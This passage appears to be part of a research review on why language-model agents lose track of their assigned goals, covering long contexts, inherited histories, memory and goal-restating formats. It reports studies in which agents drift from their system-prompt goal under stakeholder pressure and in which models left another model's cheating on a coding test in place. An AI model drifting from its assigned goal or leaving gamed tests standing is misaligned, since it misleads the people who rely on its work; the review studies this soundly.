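The grid task gives the best evidence on whether prompt length hurts performance. When the researchers drew the grid in text characters, most models got worse with more demonstrations. When they gave the positions as coordinates, the Gemini models steadily improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro also improved when it saw the grid as images, although images use more tokens than text. If length alone had caused the decline, the images should have hurt performance at least as much as the text characters did.

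Ruoss and colleagues call the declines "in-context interference". In the grid and cheetah tasks, the models chose worse legal moves rather than making more illegal ones. The grid's target was in a new place each time, so an agent that headed for a demonstration's target would make this kind of mistake, but so would one that misread the map. The researchers leave the cause open.

LMAct ruled out a simpler explanation, that the models couldn't find and copy the right actions from the prompt. When the prompt contained one episode and the test repeated it exactly, all the models except o1-mini performed well. But the prompts didn't describe the task, so the agents had to work out what to do from the demonstrations alone. LMAct therefore shows that extra demonstrations can make an agent worse, but not that they can draw it away from a stated goal.

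### How models handle long contexts in 2026

All the models in those agent experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and long prompts have become less of a problem since. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, the overall score for the full range was 24.3% lower than the score for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning.

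The decline also depended on the task. Over the full range, GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 for learning from labelled examples but 47 for retrieving information, down from 88 over the shorter range. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly, with 98 for learning from examples and 50 for retrieval, down from 85.

If agents follow the same pattern, a very long prompt could make them favour the examples over the goal. They would still pick up what many examples have in common but might struggle to find the one line that states their task. This is speculative, because the retrieval test asked models to connect eight related items scattered through the text, which is much harder than finding a line that begins "Your task is to".

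Newer models did better on other retrieval tests. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) report that leading commercial models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were nearly perfect at recalling facts from prompts of 512,000 tokens. The models were much weaker at tracking changes. They often did no better than a simple guessing strategy when they had to follow balls under cups through a long series of swaps without writing code. Across the wider set of 30 models, performance on tracking changes and learning patterns fell by as much as 80% as prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

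One of the LEAPS tasks resembles an agent's situation. The model reads a history of commands that served several parallel goals, then has to write the next command for one of them. Some wrong answers may be commands that would suit another goal. Those errors would be very informative, but the score only measures whether each answer is right.

Yen and colleagues also describe an error that looks like example anchoring. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to predict a market movement from a prompt of 128,000 tokens. It inferred from two examples that the answer should match the last number in the data, and ignored the rest of the prompt, which contained plenty of evidence against that rule.

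Task difficulty often matters as much as prompt length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well with 128,000 tokens until the questions became harder. But longer prompts commonly reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no drop.

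Position can matter in much shorter prompts. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and found that both models used evidence near the middle least. An agent's task line ends up near the middle during a long ReAct run, so the goal's position in the prompt may matter more than the prompt's total length.

Developers can also avoid long prompts. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when software frequently condenses their context. On long software-engineering tasks, performance did not collapse even when the model took at most one action before each fresh context. The effect on example anchoring would depend on what the condensed version keeps, and a summary that dropped the goal but kept the examples could make anchoring worse.

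### More chances or a stronger pull

A longer run can produce more failures even if the examples' influence stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of taking up the example's goal, and never recovers once it does. The chance that this has happened after n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten steps and 33% after forty. If length itself strengthened the examples' influence, the chance per step would also rise during the run. A success rate for whole runs can't show whether that is happening, and nobody appears to have measured the rate per step.

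The available evidence better fits the "more chances" explanation. Contrary examples can override an instruction even in a short prompt, while tens of thousands of meaningless tokens had little effect in the trading simulation. The ALFWorld collapse happened without a large change in prompt length. Length probably also has an indirect effect, because a model that loses track of its goal is more easily swayed by the examples. For current models, that effect should be small in a prompt of a few thousand tokens, unless the goal's position in the prompt weakens its influence.

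Twenty demonstrations of heating would probably mislead an agent with a cooling task more than two would, because they repeat the wrong goal, whether or not they make the prompt much longer. In a normal ReAct run, though, the number of demonstrations stays fixed, and the agent's own actions are the patterns that accumulate.

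## When the agent's own history acts as the example

The record of an agent's current run has the same form as the demonstrations in its prompt. After twenty steps of a kitchen task, the prompt contains the two example trajectories that the developer chose and the agent's own unfinished one, and the model may continue the patterns in that one too.

### Demonstrations nobody chose

An agent's history most resembles a few-shot example when one session contains several tasks. Suppose a user asks a household agent to heat an apple and then to cool a tomato. If the software keeps earlier exchanges in the prompt, the model sees a complete heating trajectory, including its task line, before it sees the cooling task, just as it would with a mismatched example. Systems that retrieve past trajectories for each new task, like the one Ferraz and colleagues tested, deliberately place earlier trajectories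 before the new task.

Within a single task, the agent's history is less like a few-shot example. The history comes after the current goal and normally shows the agent pursuing it, so an agent that copies its history will usually repeat a method or a mistake rather than pursue a different goal. The history also contains facts the agent needs, such as that the tomato is already in the fridge, whereas the agent doesn't need to know about the apple in the example.

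Mistakes in a model's own history can lead it to make more mistakes, even in a very simple task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so an earlier mistake did not make every later answer count as wrong.

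At turn 100, accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history had no errors, which suggests that length alone did them little harm. Planted errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from other benchmarks and estimated that 48% of those in ALFWorld and 33% of those in WebShop resembled this effect. These estimates are rough because they rely on descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake only because it still doesn't know the right command.

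### Taking over from a drifting agent

The closest evidence of agents taking a goal from their context comes from *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). They reused Arike and colleagues' trading simulation to test GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, along with reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also included GPT-4o mini, which had drifted in the original study.

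They scored the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money

The score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that suit the assigned goal and 1 when none of it is. An agent that has bought stocks that don't suit the goal can return to 0 by selling them.

In the first experiment, the system prompt told agents to maximise profit and ignore emissions, while stakeholder messages pressed them to protect the environment. Over 30 steps, drift stayed at or very near zero for every model except GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, gave it to the newer models as their own history, and let them continue for ten steps under the same pressure. Two other experiments changed the goal partway through.

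| Experiment | Whose history | Goal pursued in the history | Current goal | Models that reliably followed the current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover under pressure | GPT-4o mini's, 30 steps | Profit, drifting towards low emissions | Profit | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after a change of goal | GPT-4o mini's, 26 or 42 steps | Low emissions, including ten steps after it should have switched | Profit | GPT-5.1; also Gemini with reasoning after the shorter history |
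| Goal reversal | The model's own, 15 steps | Profit | Low emissions | GPT and Gemini models, Claude with reasoning |

In the takeover under pressure, Qwen and Gemini without reasoning generally made trades that increased the drift. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the profit goal but pursued it poorly. Most models varied a lot across the ten runs.

After the change of goal, most models recognised that they should now maximise profit. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission ones that GPT-4o mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. The score can overstate this drift. Suppose an agent inherits $80 million in unsuitable stocks and $20 million in suitable ones, then receives $10 million at each of ten steps. If it puts all the new money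 into suitable stocks and sells nothing, it still scores 0.4.

Some of this behaviour probably came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini consistently followed its goal when the system prompt included the sentence about existing holdings, but drifted after the takeover under pressure when the researchers removed it. In another run, Qwen identified two low-emission holdings as prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had received no "explicit sell orders".

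A second simulation produced less inherited drift. Agents sorted an emergency-room queue and had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressured them to prioritise the sickest. When agents took over a pressured run from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen inherited notable drift. After a change of goal, Qwen and Gemini without reasoning did not fully recover. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Old mistakes also disappear as patients leave the queue, while an unsuitable stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

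### How close this comes to goal substitution

An agent that buys low-emission stocks when its goal is profit meets the behavioural part of the definition of goal substitution, because it takes steps that serve another goal instead of its own. An agent that merely fails to sell old stocks does not, because it takes no new step towards the other goal.

It is harder to show that the trades in the history caused the drift. The newer models had already completed 30 steps of their own under the same pressure without drifting, so neither pressure nor a long history is enough to explain the result. But GPT-4o mini's history also included the model's written reasons, and it left behind a portfolio of low-emission stocks. The simulation also sends praise once an agent starts to drift, and in a printed excerpt from one takeover, Qwen mentions the "positive recognition" that the fund has received. A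 model could reasonably read such a record as a sign that the fund had changed its policy.

As in the original study, the repeated runs also continued from a single recorded history, so the effect of a different one is unknown.

The goal reversal experiment gives clearer evidence. Each model first traded for profit, as instructed, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to require low emissions. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. Qwen and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. In one transcript, Claude ranked the stocks by growth and split its whole budget between two oil companies. Claude with reasoning usually noticed the edit, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

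This looks very much like goal substitution, but the experiment lacks a control. During the last ten steps, the messages pressed agents to pursue profit, so some models might have pursued it even without the earlier trades. Repeating the test with no history, or with a history of buying low-emission stocks, would have checked this.

Nobody presented the history as an example either, so any goal the models took up came from their history rather than a demonstration. As in Camassa and Shiller's tests, the contrary behaviour came after the instruction, which probably makes this a harder case than a ReAct prompt.

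A general tendency to obey the system prompt does not explain which models resisted being led by a history. In a separate test, a user message contradicted the system prompt's goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen followed it the next most often, although it was one of the models most easily led by a history. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, but had switched goals reliably in the reversal experiment.

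### Handoffs between newer models

Many products now switch models during a session, for instance to save money on easy steps, so models inherit another model's history outside experiments too. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) separates two ways this history could affect the new model. Its results may depend on whether the earlier sessions succeeded or failed, or it may adopt the old model's ways of reasoning and using tools. Only the second resembles following an example, since a model that inherits a broken file may fail without imitating anything.

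Recent frontier models still have some trouble when they take over another model's session. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test, before the tested model took over. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many cases they pointed out the cheating but left it in place. This is weak evidence of imitation, because they had apparently understood the problem. They may have been reluctant to undo another model's work.

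Imitation of style seems to fade quickly. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a substitute model's writing shifts towards that of the model it replaces. The shift shrinks within one or two turns, though some of it remains at turn 12. In most cases, it carries over only weakly to an unrelated task. If goals behaved the same way, a history from a different task would do less harm than one from the same task, but the study did not test goals.

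### Memories that come back as examples

An agent with a long-term memory chooses its examples automatically. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, which ran mostly on GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each new task, the software retrieved one to four similar records from the agent's memory and put them in the prompt as examples.

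The researchers found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, which they call "experience-following". They measured similarity differently for each agent. For health records, they compared the questions' meanings using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers, and used a plagiarism detector to compare the code. For driving, they used distances between the cars' situations and between their paths. For network traffic, they averaged the differences between measurements such as packet rates and used embeddings to compare the agents' answers.

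This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because two agents that had never seen each other's work would also write similar code for nearly identical questions. According to the paper's appendix, the driving score compares the agent's path with the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of imitation, although this may be an error in the description.

Xiong and colleagues got better evidence from a second test, in which they ran the driving agent with the same retrieved records but replaced its stored paths with correct ones. The agent immediately performed better, so errors in the stored paths had been harming later tasks. When the agent stored everything it did, the gap between using its own paths and using correct ones widened over time, because each flawed path could become an example for the next. When it stored only good paths, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

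The choice of which records to keep made a large difference.

| What the agent kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that had led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
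| The same, minus rarely used records as well | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

The last policy shrank the health-records memory from about 1,000 records to 248 with no loss of accuracy. But the best results depended on checking outputs against the correct answers, which a deployed agent seldom has. When a language model judged the records instead, deleting those it rated unhelpful cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

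Xiong and colleagues' results show that faulty examples lead to faulty work. This problem is broader than goal substitution, which here would mean answering the retrieved question instead of the new one. They did not check whether any agent did that, though the code for the health-records agent might have revealed it.

### Errors that survive deletion

Deleting a bad record may not remove its influence. Suppose an agent finds a tomato in the microwave by luck and stores the rule "look in the microwave first". Later runs follow the rule, and some succeed. If the developer deletes the rule but the software keeps deriving new rules from old runs, it may well derive the same one again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". They distinguish it from error propagation, in which an agent reuses the faulty record.

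Their remedy is to store trajectories and outcomes but never the lessons drawn from them. For each task, the agent either uses past trajectories directly or writes guidance based on them and then discards it. These are the results on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks after 500 training attempts.

| Memory | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
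| Trajectories | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Stored lessons | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Both | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Trajectories with temporary guidance | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

Every kind of memory helped in this game, so examples that nobody chose are often good. But when Wang and colleagues kept the temporary guidance for later tasks, Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% and Qwen's from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models' success rates also fell on WebShop.

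That comparison shows that stored lessons can hurt performance, but not that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons. To look for such a link, the researchers flagged a lesson if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from runs exposed to a flagged lesson, with a gap of up to 55 points. Wang and colleagues do not treat the link as causal. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they may retrieve the same lessons and fail for other reasons.

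They also tested the immediate effect of incorrect lessons on 30 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. The difference between incorrect lessons and none is about one task, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that correct lessons help than that incorrect ones hurt.

### When the model knows the attempt is wrong

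Agents often keep failed attempts in their context to try to learn from them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, first with no extra material and then with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. They asked the models to check each supplied solution before writing a new one.

Most models did worse with the drafts, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics. On hard problems from a 2025 competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 18.8% with one wrong draft. GPT-5 fell only from 87.5% to 81.7%, and the strongest models barely changed on some other problem sets. The researchers chose problems that good open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the drops would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of problems.

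To find out what the models copied, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the difference between two answers is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' new answers were closer to the wrong draft when the models had seen it, so they had picked up some of its structure. Under the definitions used here, this would count as copying a method, and the draft and the new attempt had the same goal.

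Accuracy still dropped substantially on every set except one that mainly tests knowledge, even when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them against copying it. A model can also reject the draft and still be influenced by it. In runs where a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models partly or fully recovered and sometimes beat their scores without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much worse.

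This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning removes the effect of past errors, especially as both studies used Qwen3 models. The tasks may explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models added numbers without referring back to their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues instructed their models to examine a full solution. Reasoning may protect a model from past errors mainly when it leads the model to work without referring to them.

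The remedies Cheng and colleagues tried support this idea. In one, the model first wrote a new strategy, then kept only the correct and useful parts of the draft. On a set of science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to its 47.0% without a draft. Asking the model to revise the draft raised its score only to 33.3%. Training the model to start again after finding an error also helped, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

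### Advice from the makers of Manus

Developers have noticed similar problems. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) describes lessons from building Manus, a general-purpose agent. One is "Don't Get Few-Shotted". When Manus helps to review 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its context is full of them. Ji's team adds small variations to the wording, order and layout of the records to break the pattern.

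The advice comes from practitioners' experience, and Ji gives no measurements. Camassa and Shiller's experiments offer some indirect support, since models followed an instruction more often when the replies contradicting it varied. But those replies differed in content, and it is less clear that changing the layout of otherwise similar records would help.

Ji also recommends leaving failed actions in the context, again without published measurements. Ji thinks a model that sees a failed action and the resulting error message is less likely to try that action again. This partly conflicts with the first piece of advice, because the model might instead copy the failed action.

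The two can be partly reconciled. An error message shows at once that a command does not work, while a wrong mathematical solution looks plausible until someone finds the mistake. In Verma and colleagues' tests, adding failed commands to the ALFWorld examples raised the success of all the GPT models. Still, a visible record of failure is not always enough, as *DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents keep repeating actions even when their summaries are designed to preserve what they have already done.

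### Trimming the history

If old actions mislead an agent, one remedy is to remove them. In *HiAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had an agent write a subgoal before acting. Once the agent judged the subgoal complete, the software replaced the detailed record of those steps with a short summary. The agent could ask for the details if it needed them.

In tests with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of long task, this raised the average success rate from 21% to 42% and shortened the context by 35%. The success rate rose from 10% to 60% for changing a car tyre but stayed at 50% for moving objects between rooms. The samples were probably small, since each task's success rate is a multiple of 5%.

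Trimming the history explains only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison, writing subgoals while keeping the full history raised success by 30 percentage points, and hiding the finished steps added another 20. The 20-point gain does not show that the agent had been imitating its old actions, since a shorter prompt may have just made the relevant facts easier to find.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests this more directly, using agents that choose which candidates to try next. When the researchers removed earlier results from the prompt but let the agents use them through a statistical tool, the agents strayed further from the candidates they had already tried. The effect on performance was mixed, and the paper suggests that staying close can help when good candidates resemble one another.

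Whether trimming helps also depends on which model produced the history. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that when a stronger coding model takes over from a weaker one, removing the weaker model's trajectory restores quality best. When a weaker model takes over from a stronger one, removing the trajectory lowers quality, even if the stronger model's code edits remain.

Developers can also move the history out of the prompt without deleting it. In *AgentBaton* (2026), a stronger model that took over from a weaker one generally did at least as well with the history in a log file as with it in the prompt. Summarizing the history is riskier. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared chains of agents that passed on notes with a single agent that kept its memory. GPT-6.1 Sol reached its goal 57% of the time late in a chain, compared with 74% when its memory was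 intact. Across the models tested, most of the loss came from repeatedly compressing the notes.

Trimming the agent's history may also give demonstrations more influence. Hu and colleagues kept one demonstration in the prompt throughout, so it took up a larger share of the prompt as the history shrank. If that demonstration had not matched the task, cutting the agent's record of pursuing the right goal might have made it more influential, but none of these studies tested trimming with a mismatched demonstration.

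## Restating the current goal at every step

If an agent loses track of its goal among examples and old actions, the simplest remedy is to write the goal again just before the next action. Rozanov and Rei ran the most detailed tests of this with StateAct, an agent they made by adding lines to ReAct's format. Adding a goal line to ReAct raised average success in two of their three environments and lowered it in the third. They didn't score which goal the agents pursued, so the tests can't show whether the line stops an agent from pursuing an example's goal.

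### How StateAct works

At every step, the model writes the goal, the agent's state (its location and whatever it is holding), a thought and an action. This step comes from an ALFWorld task, just after the agent finds a tomato.

| Part | What the model writes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Put a clean tomato in fridge" | Repeats the task |
| State | At countertop 1, holding nothing | Tracks progress |
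| Thought | It has found the tomato and needs to take it | Chooses the next move |
| Action | "take tomato 1" | Goes to the game |

Rozanov and Rei write the output at step t as (g₀, sₜ, rₜ, aₜ), for goal, state, reasoning and action. The goal's subscript stays at 0 because the goal should never change during a task. But no software inserts the goal, so the model has to copy it correctly at every step.

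To teach the format, they added goal and state lines to every step of ReAct's examples. This made the ALFWorld examples about one and a half times as long.

The format would make a wrongly copied goal visible. If an agent told to cool a tomato wrote "put a hot apple in fridge" in its goal line, a simple program could detect the mismatch. Rozanov and Rei ran a similar check on the state lines, comparing them with the state implied by the agent's successful actions, and found them 88% accurate with GPT-3.5. They report no such figure for the goal lines. Even a correct goal line would not show that the agent is pursuing that goal, since an agent can write that it needs to cool the tomato and then heat it.

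A wrong goal line could seriously mislead an agent, because the text just before an action strongly influences it. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) examines a small Llama model partway through a task to heat an apple, when the agent was holding the apple in front of an open microwave. With no thought in the prompt, the model already favoured the heat command. Adding a thought about heating the apple made it more confident, while adding a thought about cooling the apple in the microwave or an irrelevant remark about eating a hot dog made wrong actions more likely. This was a single moment in one task, but it suggests that a restated goal can steer an agent towards either right or wrong actions.

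StateAct also restates the examples' goals. In its printed prompt for heating tasks, 18 goal lines about heating an apple or an egg come before the model's first goal line about the current task. If each repetition counted as new evidence, as in the earlier toy calculation, the method would strengthen the examples' goals before the current one. This matters less when the examples show the right task type, but the method could backfire when they show the wrong one.

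### What the goal line contributes

Rozanov and Rei tested each part of the format separately on five open models, using 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 each from WebShop and TextCraft. The table gives success rates averaged over the models. "Actions only" means the agent wrote no thoughts.

| Environment and starting format | No extra line | Goal line | State line | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, actions only | 51% | 63% | 51% | 56% |
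| ALFWorld, ReAct | 58% | 65% | 58% | 66% |
| WebShop, actions only | 19% | 24% | 31% | 29% |
| WebShop, ReAct | 26% | 18% | 18% | 28% |
| TextCraft, actions only | 27% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| TextCraft, ReAct | 23% | 30% | 34% | 31% |

The 66% for the full method on ALFWorld appears elsewhere in the paper as 68%, because Gemma's score differs between two tables.

Adding the goal line to ReAct raised the average by seven points on ALFWorld and TextCraft but lowered it by eight on WebShop. Every model improved on TextCraft, by 4 to 11 points, and got worse on WebShop, by 2 to 12. The ALFWorld results were much less consistent across models.

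| Model | ReAct on ALFWorld | With goal line | With state line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 44% | 53% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 64% | 73% |

Qwen2.5-7B accounts for about three-quarters of the average gain. The average for the other four models rises only from 70% to 72%. If we treat the runs as independent, the margin of error on each model's difference is roughly 7 to 12 points, so only Qwen2.5-7B's gain is clearly larger than chance variation would explain.

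Even that gain may have little to do with the goal. The same model scored even higher, 44%, when it wrote its location and inventory instead of its goal. It also scored 31% with no thoughts at all, so something about ReAct's format was hurting it, and adding either line largely fixed the problem.

The actions-only tests on ALFWorld are better evidence that the goal line helps. It helped all five models, by 3 to 21 points, while the state line left the average unchanged. Perhaps the goal line helps most when nothing else in the output reminds the agent of its task. ReAct agents often mention the goal in their thoughts already, so an extra line would add less. But the goal line did nothing for actions-only agents on TextCraft, so this explanation doesn't cover every environment.

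#### Why WebShop is different

The goal line made ReAct worse on WebShop, where it might have been expected to help most against anchoring because the product in the one example seldom matches the current request. WebShop tasks last at most 15 steps, so an agent has less time to forget its request, and the goal line repeats a long sentence about size, price and other features. Rozanov and Rei suspect that WebShop's pages already contain so much text that wordy thoughts confuse the model.

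Adding either line alone to ReAct lowered the average to 18%, while adding both raised it to 28%, which is harder to explain. Repeating the goal is probably not harmful in itself, since the full method does it too and scored higher. Without thoughts, the goal line helped four of the five models on WebShop, but Mistral's success rate fell from 32% to zero. That looks more like a formatting failure than a change in what the agent was trying to buy.

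An earlier version of the paper, which tested GPT-3.5, also shows how much the format matters. Removing the goal line from the full method lowered success on ALFWorld from 77% to 74%, or about four tasks. Writing the same content as JSON, a common data format, lowered success to 59%, below ReAct. Accepting "put" commands with slightly wrong wording had raised the full method's score by 27 points. Both effects are much larger than the goal line's. On 500 WebShop tasks, removing the goal line raised success from 17% to 20%.

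### Fewer steps, mostly for other reasons

StateAct also finishes tasks in fewer steps. These are the averages for GPT-3.5 on ALFWorld.

| Agent | Average steps |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.49 |
| Full StateAct | 19.11 |
| Without the goal line | 20.09 |
| Without the state line | 22.50 |
| Without thoughts | 23.76 |

The version without the goal line still saved more than 11 of the 12 steps, so most of the saving does not come from that line. Removing the state line or the thoughts added more steps than removing the goal line did, but even those versions were much faster than ReAct. The averages cover the whole test set, including failed runs, which can continue until they reach the step limit, so they favour agents that fail less often.

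Rozanov and Rei also grouped tasks by how many steps the agent took. ReAct took 40 to 50 steps on 24 tasks and solved none. StateAct took that long on only six tasks and solved four. They conclude that tracking the state helps with long tasks, but which tasks count as long depends on each agent's behaviour. A simple task ends up in ReAct's longest group if the agent spends 45 steps reopening the same cabinets. Comparing the agents on a fixed set of tasks that need many steps would avoid this problem.

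### What these tests leave out

Every ALFWorld prompt used two examples of the same task type as the current task, so the agent had no example of a different type to copy the wrong verb from, and there was no such error for the goal line to correct. The goal line could still have prevented the agent from copying the wrong object or destination, or from forgetting the task.

Each result also comes from a single run with greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. This removes most of the randomness between runs, but the score still depends on the exact wording of the prompt. The large swings on WebShop suggest that it depended strongly on that wording.

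#### Could the code have cut off the task?

Another possibility is that the goal line looks useful for the five open models only because the software deleted the original task. The published code for these models keeps only the end of a prompt that is too long. The limit is 16,000 for most models and 8,192 for one, apparently Gemma. It seems to count characters instead of tokens, because the cut applies to a string of text. As a run went on, the code would first remove the examples and eventually the task line. A ReAct agent would then have to work out the task from its own thoughts, while a StateAct agent would still have its recent goal lines.

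Such cuts were probably rare on ALFWorld. In the printed heat example, a StateAct step is about 230 characters long, and would be perhaps 140 without the goal and state lines. Fifty ReAct steps of that length total about 7,000 characters, which is under both limits. An agent that wrote a long thought at every step could exceed them, but Gemma, which had the tighter limit, is the only model that did worse on ALFWorld when the goal line was added to ReAct. Cuts are more likely on WebShop because its pages are longer, but the goal line lowered ReAct's scores there too. Gemma did gain the most on TextCraft, from 18% to 29%, so a cut may have contributed to that result.

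The code would have removed examples much more often than tasks. With the limit of 8,192 characters, it would start cutting StateAct's first heat example within about ten steps. StateAct would lose its examples sooner than ReAct because its examples and steps are longer. In some comparisons, the agents may therefore have differed in how much of the examples they could see, as well as in whether they restated their goal. Recording the length of each prompt would show how often this happened.

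### Relating the goal to the situation

Kim and colleagues argue that stating the goal is not enough. Their agent, ReflAct, replaces ReAct's thoughts with a reflection on how its current state relates to its goal. In their example, a ReAct agent that finds a spray bottle notes that it needs to take the bottle. A ReflAct agent also notes that finding it is a step toward the goal of putting the bottle on the toilet.

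They tested variations of this idea with Llama-3.1-8B. Agents that stated only their goal, only their state, or both before acting did worse than ReAct. A version that also included a thought, closely modelled on StateAct, beat ReAct on ALFWorld but not on ScienceWorld (a set of virtual science experiments) or Jericho (a collection of text adventure games). ReflAct did best on all three.

The first three versions add a line to ReAct and also remove its thoughts, so comparing them with ReAct doesn't isolate the effect of a goal line. Rozanov and Rei's results fit the same pattern when Qwen2.5-7B is excluded. Their agents with a goal line and no thoughts then averaged 66% on ALFWorld, compared with 70% for ReAct. With Qwen2.5-7B included, the goal-line agents were ahead, at 63% compared with 58%.

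ReflAct's advantage may also come partly from reasoning more often. The printed ReAct example for placing a spray bottle has thoughts before three of its six actions, while the ReflAct version has a reflection before all six. Both agents have instructions to reason at every turn, but an agent may instead reason only as often as its example does.

An agent can state its goal correctly and still fail. In one of the printed failures, a ReAct agent had to clean a soap bar and put it on a countertop. It picked up a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back and then kept trying to return to the same cabinet. It correctly stated in its thoughts that it needed a soap bar, but it had lost track of where it had already looked. When Kim and colleagues replaced its thought with a reflection on its location and task, the agent moved on to the next cabinet.

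ReflAct's failures don't look like goal substitution either. With GPT-4o, it sometimes ran out of time while searching, or tried to use a mug when the task required a cup. With the small Llama model, it looked for soap when it only had to enter the "clean" command. But each ALFWorld example again matched the task type, so the agents had little opportunity to copy the wrong kind of goal.

### From one goal to smaller ones

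A final goal gives little guidance when an agent is still far from reaching it. In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) therefore had a model write a plan of four sub-goals before the first action. The full task stays in the prompt, and at each step the agent identifies its current sub-goal, reflects on its progress towards it and chooses an action.

They also reran ReAct and ReflAct in their own software. The table compares success on ALFWorld in the original 2025 tests and the 2026 tests.

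| Model | ReAct, 2025 | ReflAct, 2025 | ReAct, 2026 | ReflAct, 2026 | SGG-ReflAct, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 93.3% | 80.6% | 89.6% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.0% | 66.4% | 45.5% | 62.7% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 60.5% | 29.9% | 35.8% | 50.7% |

ReflAct's advantage over ReAct was similar in both sets of tests for the two GPT models, but for Llama it shrank from 31 points to 6. Jung and Jung stopped runs after 30 steps and formatted the examples as plain text, which may explain some of the difference. Still, Llama's gain depends so heavily on the setup that it is hard to credit to reflection alone. With GPT-4o, sub-goals added less than a point.

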